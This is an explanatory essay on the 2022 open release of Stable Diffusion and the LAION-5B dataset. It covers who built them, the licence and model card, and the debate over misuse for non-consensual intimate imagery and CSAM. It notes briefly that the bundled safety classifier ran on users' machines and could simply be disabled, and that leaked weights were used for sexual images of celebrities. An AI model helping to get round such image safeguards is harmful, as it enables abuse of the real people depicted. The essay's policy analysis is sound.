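# Stable Diffusion and LAION: what changed when small groups released open image generation first

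## What was released in August 2022, and by whom

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model, which produces a picture from a written description. On 22 August 2022 the groups behind it released it for anyone to download for free. CompVis, a research group at LMU Munich, had developed the underlying method with a researcher at Runway, a start-up that makes creative software. Stability AI, a London start-up, paid for the computing. The training images came from LAION-5B, a public index of 5.85 billion image links with captions that LAION, a German volunteer non-profit, had assembled. OpenAI and Google had already built text-to-image models but did not let anyone download them.

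A text-to-image model consists almost entirely of numbers, called weights. In training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights using a huge collection of captioned pictures, until the model can turn a caption into a plausible image. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and alter it. A model has open weights when anyone may download them. Stability AI (2024), in *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a submission to a US government agency, called a model "open" if its parameters, another name for weights, were publicly available. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, gave the finished model's size as about 4.2 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a DVD.

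Stable Diffusion works by latent diffusion. It starts from random noise in a compressed form of an image, removes the noise step by step, guided by the text prompt, and then decompresses the result. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the method, reports that earlier diffusion models typically worked on the full image and that training a powerful one often took hundreds of days of graphics-processor time. Compression reduced the computation needed for both training and generating images. MCML's *Revolutionizing Image Generation by AI* (2022), the Munich researchers' own announcement, stressed that the model needed only a conventional graphics card and a few seconds per image.

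People who run the model at home control it themselves, whereas a company controls the model behind its website. Requests to OpenAI's DALL-E go to OpenAI's computers, where the company can refuse them, inspect the pictures before sending them back, keep records and close accounts. In the summer of 2022 the service rejected uploaded photographs with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). OpenAI could also count violations. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that the company's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as breaches of the rules, and the users responsible lost their accounts.

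The publisher of a downloadable model can do none of this. It does not see what people ask for, so it has no comparable figure to report, and it cannot recall copies. Runway later took down its page for one version of Stable Diffusion, but that version remained available through another user's re-upload, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*.

The argument over the release is mostly about two kinds of abuse, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). NCII means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. CSAM includes generated images as well as photographs.

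### From DALL-E 2 to the public release

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022. *Move over, Photoshop* (Kahn, 2022) illustrated the news with a photorealistic corgi on a beach, generated by the system from little more than those words. At first OpenAI admitted only a limited number of trusted users. In mid-May it began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list, and on 20 July it started inviting a million more, who got some free credits and could buy more at $15 for 115. The waiting list lasted until September.

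Google described its own model, Imagen, on 23 May. Human raters preferred its pictures to those of DALL-E 2 and of the earlier latent diffusion models, 9to5Google (2022) reported, but Google released neither the code nor a public demonstration. Google Research gave several reasons in *Imagen*, including the risk of misuse and problems with the training data. Part of the data came from LAION-400M, the smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, and Google Research wrote that LAION-400M was known to contain pornographic imagery and racist slurs. The company's own tests also found that Imagen did worse on pictures of people than on other subjects and tended to produce lighter skin tones. Google left open the possibility of a later release under a framework that would balance outside scrutiny against the risks of unrestricted access.

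In July a third model, Midjourney, opened to the public as a beta. People could use it only through Discord, a chat service, with 25 free requests and then a subscription from $10 a month, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney*. By midsummer members of the public could already make convincing pictures from text, but only through companies that could refuse their requests.

Stable Diffusion came out in two stages. ActuIA, a French site that covers AI, dates the first to 10 August, when Stability AI announced that about 1,000 researchers would receive the model. CDM reported that anyone who had not been in the earlier beta test had to submit academic credentials to get the weights. Hugging Face, a company whose website developers commonly use to share models, hosted the files. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* said a public release would follow soon.

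The restriction to academic use lasted a week at most. The weights leaked, and users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, used them to make sexual images of celebrities. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the episode under 17 August. The leak probably did not prompt the public release, because Stability AI had announced its plan to release the weights a week earlier. But there was a concrete case of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) five days before the developers released them.

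From 22 August, anyone could download the weights and code. The recommended version, 1.4, had slightly more training than version 1.3, which researchers had received. Stability AI also opened DreamStudio, a website running the same model, for people who did not want to install anything. A week later, Willison compared the model with DALL-E and saw one crucial difference: "they released the whole thing".

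### The safeguards that came with the model

The developers took precautions before publishing. More than 10,000 people tested the model beforehand, and they were producing 1.7 million images a day by the time of the research release. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* said that data from this trial had gone into the preparations. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder and chief executive, said that several thousand developers and supporters had debated on Discord when it would be safe to publish. Taipei Times (2022) gave this some credit but pointed out that use of the model would now go largely unpoliced. Neither account explains what finding would have led the company to delay, so the trial is hard to assess as a safety test, though it certainly tested demand.

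The licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, let people use the model free of charge, commercially or privately, as long as they respected a list of restrictions. In Willison's summary, these included bans on using it to break the law, generate false information, discriminate against individuals or give medical advice. Anyone who shared the model had to include the licence, and anyone who built a service on it had to make the terms available to customers. Stability AI told users that ethical and legal use was "your responsibility". The restrictions meant that Stable Diffusion was not strictly open source, because the body that defines the term reserves it for licences without limits on use. Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* (2022) observed that the terms had no legal precedent, so nobody could say how they would fare in court.

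The release included a safety classifier, a separate program that checks each finished picture and blocks those it classifies as sexual. It was on by default. Stability AI wrote in its release post that the classifier was meant to remove outputs "that may not be desired by the model user" and that users could readily adjust its settings. It could do little to stop someone who wanted sexual pictures, because it ran on that person's own computer and, as ActuIA noted at the time, users could disable it.

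The last precaution was a model card, a kind of data sheet that developers publish alongside a model. Robin Rombach of CompVis and Patrick Esser of Runway, who led the work, wrote the one for Stable Diffusion. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* states that the model is for research purposes only. This is difficult to reconcile with a licence that permitted commercial use, or with a company that was selling images from the same model through DreamStudio.

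The card also lists misuses, in a passage that Rombach and Esser took from the card of DALL-E Mini, an earlier and cruder image generator. The list includes impersonating people without their consent and sexual content without the consent of the people who might see it. The item on sexual content doesn't mention the consent of the person depicted, and no item mentions children. The list therefore doesn't name the two forms of abuse that came to dominate the debate, CSAM and sexual images made without the subject's consent. Rombach and Esser do describe the list as incomplete, and the licence's ban on illegal use would cover CSAM wherever the law forbids it.

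According to the model card, LAION-5B "contains adult material" and the model was not fit for use in a product without additional safety mechanisms. CompVis and its partners released the model with this warning. Google had made much the same admission about LAION-400M three months earlier and had given it as one of its reasons for not releasing Imagen.

### Who made it and who released it

In August 2022 the parties agreed on who had done what. In its launch announcement, Stability AI said that Esser and Rombach had led the project, building on their earlier work, with support from LAION, Stability AI's own team and EleutherAI, a collective of researchers who build open models. The model card names only Rombach and Esser as developers. Latent Space, an outside observer, credited CompVis and Runway with the model and code, and Stability AI with paying for larger-scale computing. LAION supplied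 the data, and Stability AI was one of LAION's funders, so the company contributed to both the computing and the data.

Much of the press nevertheless treated Stable Diffusion as Stability AI's product, and the Munich group came to resent it. Björn Ommer, the professor who leads CompVis, told Forbes in 2023 that Stability AI had not even known of the work when his group created it. "They jumped on this wagon only later on," he said, as quoted in PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023). Mostaque replied that the company had repeatedly and publicly described itself as a collaborator with the Munich group and Runway. He had clearly credited the Munich group at least once, when he wrote in a post of 2 November 2022, shown in Ommer Lab's *Stable Diffusion in the Press*, that Stable Diffusion "came from" the group.

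Part of this quarrel arises because people use the name "Stable Diffusion" for both the method and the model released in August 2022. The Munich lab's web page for the latent diffusion paper gives "Stable Diffusion" as another name for the method, and Runway, in an interview with Esser, treated the paper and the core model as one. CompVis had published that paper and its code in December 2021, and Ommer's account fits the record as far as the method is concerned. In August 2022 the public downloaded a newly trained model of the same design. Stability AI had come late to the invention, but it provided the computers for training this model and took full part in the release.

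A sharper dispute began on 20 October, when Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face under its own account. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling it a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property. Hugging Face staff member julien-c announced the request in a public thread titled *Legal issue(s)*, said that Hugging Face did not know of any agreement between the two companies, and asked both to explain themselves there.

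Runway's chief executive replied that the new version continued the work of Esser and Rombach, that the original model's licence still applied, and that there had been no breach. He also thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation", implying that the company was a donor with no claim to ownership. Stability AI withdrew the request and the thread closed.

Commenters in the thread argued that Stability AI had never had a case. Version 1.5 was a further-trained form of an earlier version, and the licence gave everyone an irrevocable right to distribute modified versions. On the licence alone, the commenters were probably right. A private contract between the companies could have required Runway to wait, but neither side showed one. In practice, any partner could publish a new version whether or not the others thought it was ready, as Runway had just done.

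Stability AI released version 2.0 on its own in November, barely three months after the first public release, as Meyer (2022) remarked in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*. The company had filtered sexual images out of the training data for this version, while the 1.x versions were trained on lightly filtered data.

That difference gives some support to a footnote in Stability AI's 2024 submission to the US government. In it, the company wrote that CompVis had released Stable Diffusion 1.0 and Runway 1.5, and that it had itself taken over exclusive development only from 2.0 onwards. (No public version was numbered 1.0. The model card lists versions 1.1 to 1.4, so the footnote presumably refers to those.) The events of October support the company's account of 1.5, since it had tried to stop that release. For the first series, the footnote is correct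 about whose account held the files, but the company omitted that it had paid for the training and had announced the public release on its own website as "our pleasure". In the passage the footnote belongs to, the company also credits the Stable Diffusion family, apparently including the early versions, with up to 80 per cent of all AI-generated images.

Stability AI has kept to this distinction. On its *Stable Safety* page, it limits one of its child protection commitments to versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI", which excludes the 1.x models.

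## Three views of the release: justified, harmful, or bound to happen

The release immediately divided people over who should control such a tool and who should answer for its misuse, though hardly anyone disputed what the model could do. Some thought the release was justified, some thought it was harmful, and others said it was bound to happen.

### The case for releasing it

Emad Mostaque objected above all to leaving the decision to a few companies. The week before the release, he told Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that control should not rest with "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto". According to her column, which the Taipei Times carried, he worried more about public access to AI than about the harm his software could cause. He expected 99 per cent of users to have good intentions.

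Mostaque gave a fuller defence in November, when the head of Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, interviewed him for the podcast episode *Emad Mostaque*. He said people who want to hold the technology back usually agree that Indians, for example, should have it once it is safe. When he asked who would decide when it was safe, they said they would, which he found condescending.

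He also thought that companies with closed models were following a strange rule, which was to minimise their greatest possible regret rather than release a model whenever its expected benefits outweighed its expected harms. A company that follows this rule looks only at the worst case, such as a scandal that destroys it. Since people can use an image model for almost anything, there is always a terrible worst case, and the company never releases the model.

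Mostaque argued that society should deal with misuse by regulating behaviour through the law and the rules of social networks. He said bad actors already had the technology, since Russia owned tens of thousands of suitable processors and free deepfake software had existed for years. Publishing the model, he argued, let everyone else examine it and get used to it. Stability AI was also preparing a $200,000 prize for software that detects deepfakes. He did not extend his defence of openness to the very large models that OpenAI and others were building, which he thought were probably dangerous and needed more oversight.

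Parts of this defence are weak. A government with a supercomputer is a different problem from an individual who wants sexual pictures of someone he knows, and the older deepfake software required more material and skill. Mostaque also said that after ten weeks with the model, 4chan users had made little except "Cronenbergs", meaning misshapen bodies like those in David Cronenberg's horror films. That was too early to judge, because people had barely begun to adapt the model. The figure of 99 per cent was a guess. Even if it was right, the other one per cent would be more than 10,000 people, since Mostaque said in November that the model had millions of daily users.

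LAION defended the release as a benefit to research. In *LAION-5B*, the paper that presented the dataset, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) gave the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image. OpenAI had published CLIP but not the 400 million captioned images behind it, and the companies that built later models had published neither the models nor the data. Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that research had therefore "pooled into a small number of industrial research labs". With LAION-5B, they argued, outsiders could train comparable models and, for the first time, audit a dataset of that size.

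This is a good argument for giving researchers the dataset, but a weaker one for releasing a model trained on it to the public. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended that people use LAION-5B only for academic research in its current form, and advised against using it in working products without careful study of how the resulting models behaved. Yet they also listed Stable Diffusion among the successes that showed the dataset's worth. They tried to filter out illegal content but kept other potentially offensive images, including sexual ones, and labeled them so that each user could decide whether to train on them.

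Andrew Ng, a well-known teacher of machine learning, cared more about what people would make. In *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI*, a letter he wrote a few weeks after the release, he described drawing pandas for his daughter with what he called meagre skill. With an image generator, he could show her a panda doing whatever she asked for. He expected the technology to do for art what cheap phone cameras had done for photography.

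Ng praised the release as closer to "open AI" than anything OpenAI had done with DALL-E. But he named DALL-E alongside Stable Diffusion when he described the pandas, and most of the benefits he listed would come from any good image generator. The one benefit that depended on the release was that other developers could freely build Stable Diffusion into their own drawing tools, as some were already doing, because they had the model itself. Ng didn't discuss abuse.

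By 2024 Stability AI had turned these ideas into a policy argument. In *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the company told US officials that outsiders could inspect an open model for faults and biases, whereas users of a closed one had to trust its developer. A small firm could also enter the market more cheaply by adapting an open model than by training its own. OpenAI had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $100 million. A hospital or bank could run an open model on its own machines, which kept confidential data in-house and protected it from sudden changes in a supplier's prices or terms. Without open models, the company warned, a handful of firms would control AI much as a few already controlled social media.

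Stability AI conceded that open models pose "unique challenges" for preventing misuse. It proposed several layers of defence. Developers would filter training data, businesses that host a model would block unsafe requests and results, users who broke the law would face punishment, and platforms would limit the spread of harmful pictures. The company opposed new rules that might make developers liable for what other people did with their models, and thought ordinary product liability was enough.

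These layers are a sensible plan for a careful release, but in August 2022 the developers had filtered the data only lightly, and people could run the model at home without going through a hosting company. The remaining layers were the law and the platforms, which mostly act after someone has made the picture.

Others went further and argued that toolmakers should not answer for users' crimes. In September 2022 Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, asked the White House to act against releases like this one. She wrote that Stability AI "knew or should have known" that people would misuse the model, in a letter that Vote Smart has published in full. Ryan Khurana answered her in *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He argued that every general-purpose tool has bad side effects, and that the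 United States had not put gatekeepers on the internet to prevent them. He thought courts should punish the person who commits the crime, not the toolmaker, unless the maker built the tool for that purpose.

Khurana was chief of staff at a generative AI company, so he had an interest in the outcome. Stability AI made a similar argument in *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, a 2023 submission to Congress. The company compared its models to paintbrushes, typewriters and Photoshop, and wrote that the user "ultimately determines the content and usage" of what they produce.

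Khurana asked what the maker intended, while Eshoo asked what the maker could foresee. There is little to hold against Stability AI on intention, but more on foresight. Eshoo's letter quotes a message in which Mostaque told Discord users who wanted to make sexual or offensive pictures to do so on their own processors once the model was out. He clearly expected people to use the model for sexual images, and he knew that his company could not see which ones they made, although many such images are lawful and he was not inviting anyone to abuse a real person.

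### The case against

Three MIT researchers, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, made the opposing case in a late 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many readers worry about the risks of AI. They blamed OpenAI as well as Stability AI.

In their account, OpenAI had protected DALL-E 2 well by controlling what people did on its website, asking outsiders to look for weaknesses, and filtering the training data. They knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive images out of it. But OpenAI had also proved that such a model could work and had published many details of its approach. That makes it easier for the next group to raise money and build its own version, which does not have to follow OpenAI's rules.

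Less than five months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, Stability AI released a comparable model with much weaker safeguards. Hugging Face and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, helped distribute such models, and social networks could carry the resulting pictures. Casper and colleagues concluded that OpenAI, Stability AI and Hugging Face all shared responsibility for the harm. They especially criticized OpenAI's report on the risks of DALL-E 2, which contained almost nothing about the possibility that other developers would copy the model, although some had already copied OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

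They considered sexual images of real people the most serious danger. Earlier methods had required many pictures of the victim, time, or skill, and the new models required much less of all three. "If Photoshop is like a musket, Stable Diffusion is like an assault rifle," they wrote. Victims could expect little help, since police had told some of them simply to go offline.

The account is least convincing on OpenAI's role. CompVis had published latent diffusion four months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, so Stable Diffusion was not a technical copy. DALL-E 2 may still have created demand and attracted money, and Casper and colleagues reported that Stability AI had confirmed DALL-E 2 was a principal inspiration. The case against Stability AI does not depend on OpenAI's role, because it rests on the fact that the company and its partners gave everyone a capable model with safeguards that did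 not work.

Casper and colleagues wanted developers to meet some conditions before releasing anything similar. A developer should narrow what its model can do, in a way that users cannot easily reverse. It should limit access, including by withholding details that would let others rebuild the model. It should also set out all the downsides and benefits and explain why the benefits are greater. They thought neither DALL-E 2 nor Stable Diffusion met this last condition, because they saw no fundamental social benefit in either apart from entertainment.

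They wrote that generators of offensive content "were probably always inevitable", but "not this soon". With more time, regulation and safety research would have had a better chance of keeping up. They also objected that the companies were making large profits while claiming to be blameless, and they hoped that people could still avoid the same pattern with more dangerous systems. They did not estimate how much sooner the release had made these tools available, so it is hard to judge how strong their "not this soon" objection is.

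Readers disagreed in the comments, and the authors replied to most of them. One commenter imagined somebody in the 1910s rejecting film because it offered only entertainment and could spread propaganda. The authors answered that people in 1910 could easily have named other uses for film, such as education, and asked the commenter to name similar uses for image generators. Another commenter suggested replacing pages of text in slides with pictures that made the same point. The authors liked the idea but thought a model trained on scientific graphics would probably be enough, with far less scope for abuse. Neither side had evidence about whether such a narrow model would work well.

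A commenter raised a harder comparison: people use cameras for voyeurism, yet society does not restrict cameras for that reason. He took no position on deepfakes but said the decision should depend on the harms and benefits. The authors agreed, and complained that developers released models like these without trying to weigh the two.

The first commenter also noticed that the post gave no count of victims and asked, "Are we talking about 100 people a year being victimized?" The authors asked where the 100 came from and cited a 2019 study that had found about 15,000 deepfakes online. In 2022 neither side had the victim count needed to settle their disagreement. The 2019 figure counts deepfakes, not people, and it dates from three years before Stable Diffusion, so it cannot show how much abuse the new model added.

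A commenter also objected that governments should regulate the use of the technology and not its creation, as they do with gene editing. The law could treat sexual deepfakes like other sexual assaults, the commenter wrote, and anyone who thought the law too weak could lobby to change it. One of the authors did not object to regulating use, but he replied that nobody yet had good technical means of enforcing such rules, and that developers might delay more powerful models until someone did. The authors had already said that they were not asking for a government ban. The commenter was right that the law had gaps worth closing, but prosecution comes after the harm, and the police may never learn who made a picture if the model ran on a private computer.

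One reader had spent a week with Stable Diffusion and found it slower than Photoshop for making realistic fakes. The authors replied that the basic model worried them less than the tools other people were building on it. Later research by two of them and several colleagues confirmed this, finding that early abuse had mostly targeted celebrities and spread to private individuals once such tools were available.

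### Whether it would have happened anyway

When Olson told Mostaque that Stability was an ironic name for a company about to cause so much disruption, he answered that "the instability and chaos was coming anyway". Olson was uneasy about the release. She disliked the phrase "democratizing AI", because democracy depends on governance and she saw little sign of oversight. Yet she agreed that the release could not have been avoided for long, and wrote that if Stability AI had not done it, "someone else would have".

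Mostaque was less consistent about this than the remark suggests. In the November interview he called the spread of deepfakes "inevitable", but he also expected the technology to spread "because we catalyzed it". He described Stability AI as a "forcing function" that would make others open their models, and said he had not expected open models to reach anything like this quality until 2023 at the earliest. These statements are just about compatible if the company sped up something that would have happened more slowly without it. But that would mean the release did have an effect, though it is unclear how large.

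People who say the release was bound to happen often conflate two claims. One is that the release changed little, because someone would soon have published a similar model. Evidence can support or undermine that historical claim. The other is that Stability AI and its partners are therefore not to blame, a moral claim that does not follow from the first.

The excuse that someone else would do it anyway is much older than AI. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* cites Tony Blair, who defended British arms sales in 2002 by saying that another supplier would step in. The essay rejects this argument even for people who judge actions purely by their consequences. The philosopher Taliaferro (2017), answering a reader's question, was more cautious. He wrote that if nobody can prevent an injury, a utilitarian may regard it as an open question who should cause it.

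If two people independently set fire to the same house, each can truthfully say that it would have burned down anyway. If that were an excuse, neither would be to blame. Someone who causes an inevitable outcome still deserves some blame, though perhaps less, particularly if he acted to keep a more reckless person from acting first. Mostaque did not say in either interview that he was heading off a worse release by someone else.

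Software developers use the excuse too. Ehmke's *Four Reasons Not to Care About Ethics in Open Source* summarised David Widder's 2022 study of how developers of open-source deepfake software justified their work. Inevitability was one of their four main arguments. Another was that technology is just a tool, like a hammer, which is close to Khurana's comparison with Photoshop. A third was "Freedom Zero", the principle that people may run free software for any purpose. Stability AI could not consistently use that argument, since its own licence prohibited some uses.

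If someone else would have released a similar model within weeks, Stability AI also deserves little credit for the art, research and businesses that followed. Mostaque could not claim the benefits as his company's achievement and dismiss the harm as something that was coming anyway. This reasoning fails only if the other release would have been substantially different. A later group might have removed sexual images from its training data, giving the public many of the same benefits with less abuse. It might equally have been more careless than Stability AI.

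Some lawyers and legislators have approached responsibility by asking what the developer could control. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) examines whether providers as well as users can be criminally liable in Germany when users generate CSAM. It also points out that someone who releases only a model, without an app, cannot store, share or sell what people make with it. This limits what such a developer can do after release, so the choices before release matter more. An Arkansas law of April 2025 allows the attorney general to sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. By that standard, the developer's precautions matter even if the abuser could have used another tool.

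*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) responds most directly to the argument from inevitability. Casper and another co-author, Yew, had written the 2022 post, and a third, Stella Biderman, belongs to EleutherAI, which supported the original release of Stable Diffusion. The paper is about video models, some of which developers had again published with few safeguards. It describes a "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that one company's precautions achieve nothing once another has released an unsafe model.

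Kamachee and colleagues reply that obstacles work even when people can get round them. In online piracy, for example, anyone determined enough can find a pirated film, yet a study they cite found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. They expect something similar with abusive images, because many perpetrators are minors, and many of those may not persist if the tools are hard to find or use. Safeguards also prevent accidental harm, keep abusive uses from seeming normal and make it easier to single out in law those who deliberately remove them.

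The comparison with piracy fits websites that host models better than it fits developers, because a search engine can keep removing links for years, while a developer cannot control a model once people have copied it. The argument also concerns companies deciding what to do when unsafe models are already available, but in August 2022 Stability AI and its partners were deciding whether to release a model in the first place.

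Kamachee and colleagues argue that the first widely available model shapes what comes later, because users build their tools, habits and communities around it. Their example is LAION-5B, which was released in March 2022. Researchers reported child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, and LAION published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained models on the original, and people still use those models. If Kamachee and colleagues are right, a lightly filtered model that is released first can do lasting damage, even if a safer rival follows a few months later.

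Kamachee and colleagues accept that powerful open models are "likely inevitable" and useful for research and for preventing a concentration of power. They do not claim that such models do more harm than good overall, and they do not want to stop open releases. They ask developers to filter training data, test how easily users can retrain a model for abuse, and open access in stages. Stability AI took a similar position in 2024, when it said that its own layers of defence worked by "introducing barriers to misuse". Such barriers are worth building only if one developer's precautions make a difference.

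After Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022, some people inside Stability AI were uncomfortable that others could use the model to make sexual images. The team discussed it and decided not to release any more models capable of that. Fortune (2022) reported that Mostaque told users in November that a model able to produce images of both children and pornography was a recipe for disaster, so the company had to prevent one or the other. The same concern applied to the model it had released in August.

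### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values. A high number of victims will not change the mind of someone who believes that toolmakers are never responsible for their users' crimes. But most people in this debate made arguments that depended on facts they did not yet have.

The most important question is how soon another group would have published a comparable open model. If it would have happened within a few weeks, the release made little difference, good or bad, unless the first model to arrive shapes everything after it. If it would have taken a year or more, Casper and colleagues have a serious complaint, which has to be weighed against Mostaque's serious achievement.

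The number of victims matters for the same reason, but a total is not enough because people were making sexual deepfakes before 2022. The relevant figure is how much abuse Stable Diffusion added, including any by people who would otherwise have lacked the skill.

Blame also depends on whether the developers had a safer option. They could have filtered the training data more strictly or kept the model behind a website, as OpenAI did. If either choice would have prevented much of the abuse without major drawbacks, even someone who favours open models would find it difficult to defend the release in the form it took. If users would quickly have undone the filtering, blame shifts from the developers' choice of data towards their decision to publish the weights.

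The benefits also have to be checked against what people could have done without the release. Ng, for example, could have drawn his daughter's pandas with DALL-E. The case for release therefore has to rest on what people could do only with the model itself, such as inspect it, adapt it, run it privately or build on it without a company's permission.

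## What the dataset and the model took to build

How soon another group could have released a comparable model depends partly on how hard Stable Diffusion was to make. It needed billions of captioned images and a lot of computing power. At the start of 2021, hardly anyone outside a few large companies had that many captioned images. By the summer of 2022, a small organisation could get nearly everything it needed to build such a model, mostly because other people had released what they had made for free.

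### LAION's volunteers and their first dataset

OpenAI presented CLIP and the first DALL-E in January 2021. Christoph Schuhmann, who teaches physics and computer science at a school in Hamburg, was then spending time on a Discord server for AI enthusiasts. He decided at once that it would be bad for society if one, two or three companies controlled the technology, according to Gulf News' *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher's free database*, a reprint of a Bloomberg feature from April 2023. In Helmholtz's *Artificial intelligence for all* (2023), another LAION organiser gave the more scientific reason that the group wanted an image generator researchers could study freely.

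In the spring of 2021 Schuhmann wrote what he called "a huge spaghetti code" in Google Colab, a service that runs programs on Google's computers, and asked for help on Discord. One person who answered, who later turned out to be 15, wrote a server that handed out small jobs to many Colab sessions, which uploaded the results to Google Drive. CTPwiki's *LAION* quotes this account from an interview with Schuhmann. The group had 3 million captioned images within a few weeks and 400 million after three months.

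LAION released the LAION-400M dataset in August 2021. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) wrote in *LAION-400M* that the largest known collections of captioned images contained between 400 million and about a billion, and that nobody had published any of them. To test their own, they trained an open copy of DALL-E on 7.2 million of the images, using a single gaming graphics card. They judged the pictures it produced good enough to show that training was working. The test was too small to show much about the dataset, but it gives an idea of the equipment the volunteers had.

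Hugging Face got in touch less than an hour after LAION announced the dataset. Schuhmann wrote on Discord that $5,000 would probably pay for a billion image-text pairs, and somebody who later became Midjourney's chief engineer offered the money. Then Emad Mostaque joined the chat and offered to pay for computing unconditionally. The volunteers, who built the dataset without pay, took him for a crank, but after about four weeks they had access to processors that would normally have cost $9,000 or $10,000. When LAION announced LAION-5B in March 2022, it thanked Hugging Face, Stability AI and a company named Doodlebot for computing resources.

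### Collecting 5.85 billion captioned images

LAION worked from existing snapshots of the web published by Common Crawl, a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008. Common Crawl releases a new snapshot roughly every month, each covering about 3 billion pages. LAION's software searched these files for images with alt-text, the short description a web page can supply for people who cannot see the picture, and used that text as the caption. Researchers had earlier built datasets by having people label images, which produced better descriptions but limited the well-known MS-COCO collection to 330,000 images.

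Alt-text is often useless as a caption, because many website owners fill it with keywords for search engines. LAION therefore used CLIP to score automatically how well captions described their images. It first rented about 300 small cloud computers, each with two virtual processors and one gigabyte of memory, to download the images. The software removed duplicates, images under 5 kilobytes and captions shorter than five characters before CLIP scored the remaining pairs.

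CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, u, and a caption into another list of the same length, v. LAION measured how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score lies between −1 and 1, and a higher score means a better match. Schuhmann and colleagues removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26. They chose these thresholds by looking at samples, and both were slightly looser than the 0.3 used for the smaller LAION-400M. The filtering removed about 90 per cent of some 50 billion candidate pairs and left 5.85 billion. Of these, 2.32 billion had English captions, 2.26 billion had captions in other languages, and 1.27 billion had text that the software could not assign to a language, such as product names.

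By a rough estimate, this took about five months. Each cloud computer processed 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes, so 300 of them processed 200,000 to 300,000 links a minute. At that rate, 50 billion links would take 116 to 174 days. The datasheet in *Appendix (LAION-5B)* gives a matching period, September 2021 to January 2022.

A richer organisation could have rented more computers and finished sooner, but websites block visitors who request too many files at once. LAION dealt with this by drawing its links at random from a pool of 500 million, which spread the requests over many sites.

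The cost is less clear. Schuhmann told Bloomberg that LAION could do the work "with maybe a budget of $10,000 from donors". That probably covers only what the group spent in cash. LAION reported in its announcement of the dataset that the version of CLIP it had used for filtering could process 1,800 images a second on one processor. Scoring 50 billion images at that speed takes about 7,700 processor-hours, which would cost around $31,000 at $4 an hour. Volunteers did some of the scoring on their own computers, and sponsors lent others. Even at full price, the computing for the largest public dataset of its kind would probably have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

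Anyone who wanted the images had to download them from the links, which took about a week with ten computers and free software from LAION.

### Sexual images and the research-only advice

LAION used CLIP to find and remove illegal images, but missed some child sexual abuse material. It kept lawful sexual images and labelled them using a classifier that scored every image for how likely it was to be sexual or otherwise unsafe. The classifier flagged about 3 per cent of the images, or some 175 million. On a test set of 3,000 hand-labelled images, it was right 96 per cent of the time.

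LAION kept sexual images in the dataset because researchers who study how to clean datasets need uncleaned ones. Schuhmann gave Bloomberg a similar reason for keeping violent images, which he thought would help people develop software to detect violence. This makes sense for a research collection, but anyone who trained an image generator on the dataset would also train it on the sexual images unless they chose to remove them.

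Rombach and Esser apparently did not filter out sexual content when training the first versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION-5B came with scores for sexual content and for the likelihood of a watermark. In the model card, CompVis lists filters for the later stages of training based on image size, predicted visual appeal, and the likelihood of a watermark, but none for sexual content.

LAION gave its research-only advice more strongly in the datasheet, writing that putting a model into production with the dataset as it stood would be "neither safe nor responsible". It also ruled out military and surveillance uses. But these warnings were only advice, because LAION published LAION-5B under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use with attribution. Romain Beaumont of LAION, who wrote the March 2022 announcement, even suggested training image generators like DALL-E on the dataset,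 while advising against turning the data into finished products.

LAION must have expected somebody to train an image generator. In May 2022, Mostaque told Schuhmann that he wanted to provide Robin Rombach with computing time, which is how Schuhmann came into contact with Rombach. Three months later, Stability AI began selling images from the finished model. The company had helped pay for a dataset whose creators advised against this kind of use.

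Before publication, LAION asked the University of Washington whether the work needed an ethics review. The university said it did not, because the data was public and LAION was not intervening in anyone's life. The ethics reviewers at NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, found no serious problem. The people in the pictures had no say, and LAION acknowledged in the datasheet that some of them might never have agreed to the upload.

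### How latent diffusion works

Rombach and colleagues developed latent diffusion after noticing that most of the information in a digital image is fine detail that people barely perceive. A model that works on pixels uses much of its computation on that detail, so they split image generation between two networks and trained them separately.

The first is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses the image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and its decoder turns the latent back into an image that looks almost the same. A 512 by 512 pixel image with three colour values per pixel contains 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion's encoder makes the grid eight times smaller in each direction and stores four values at each point, so the latent is 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than the image.

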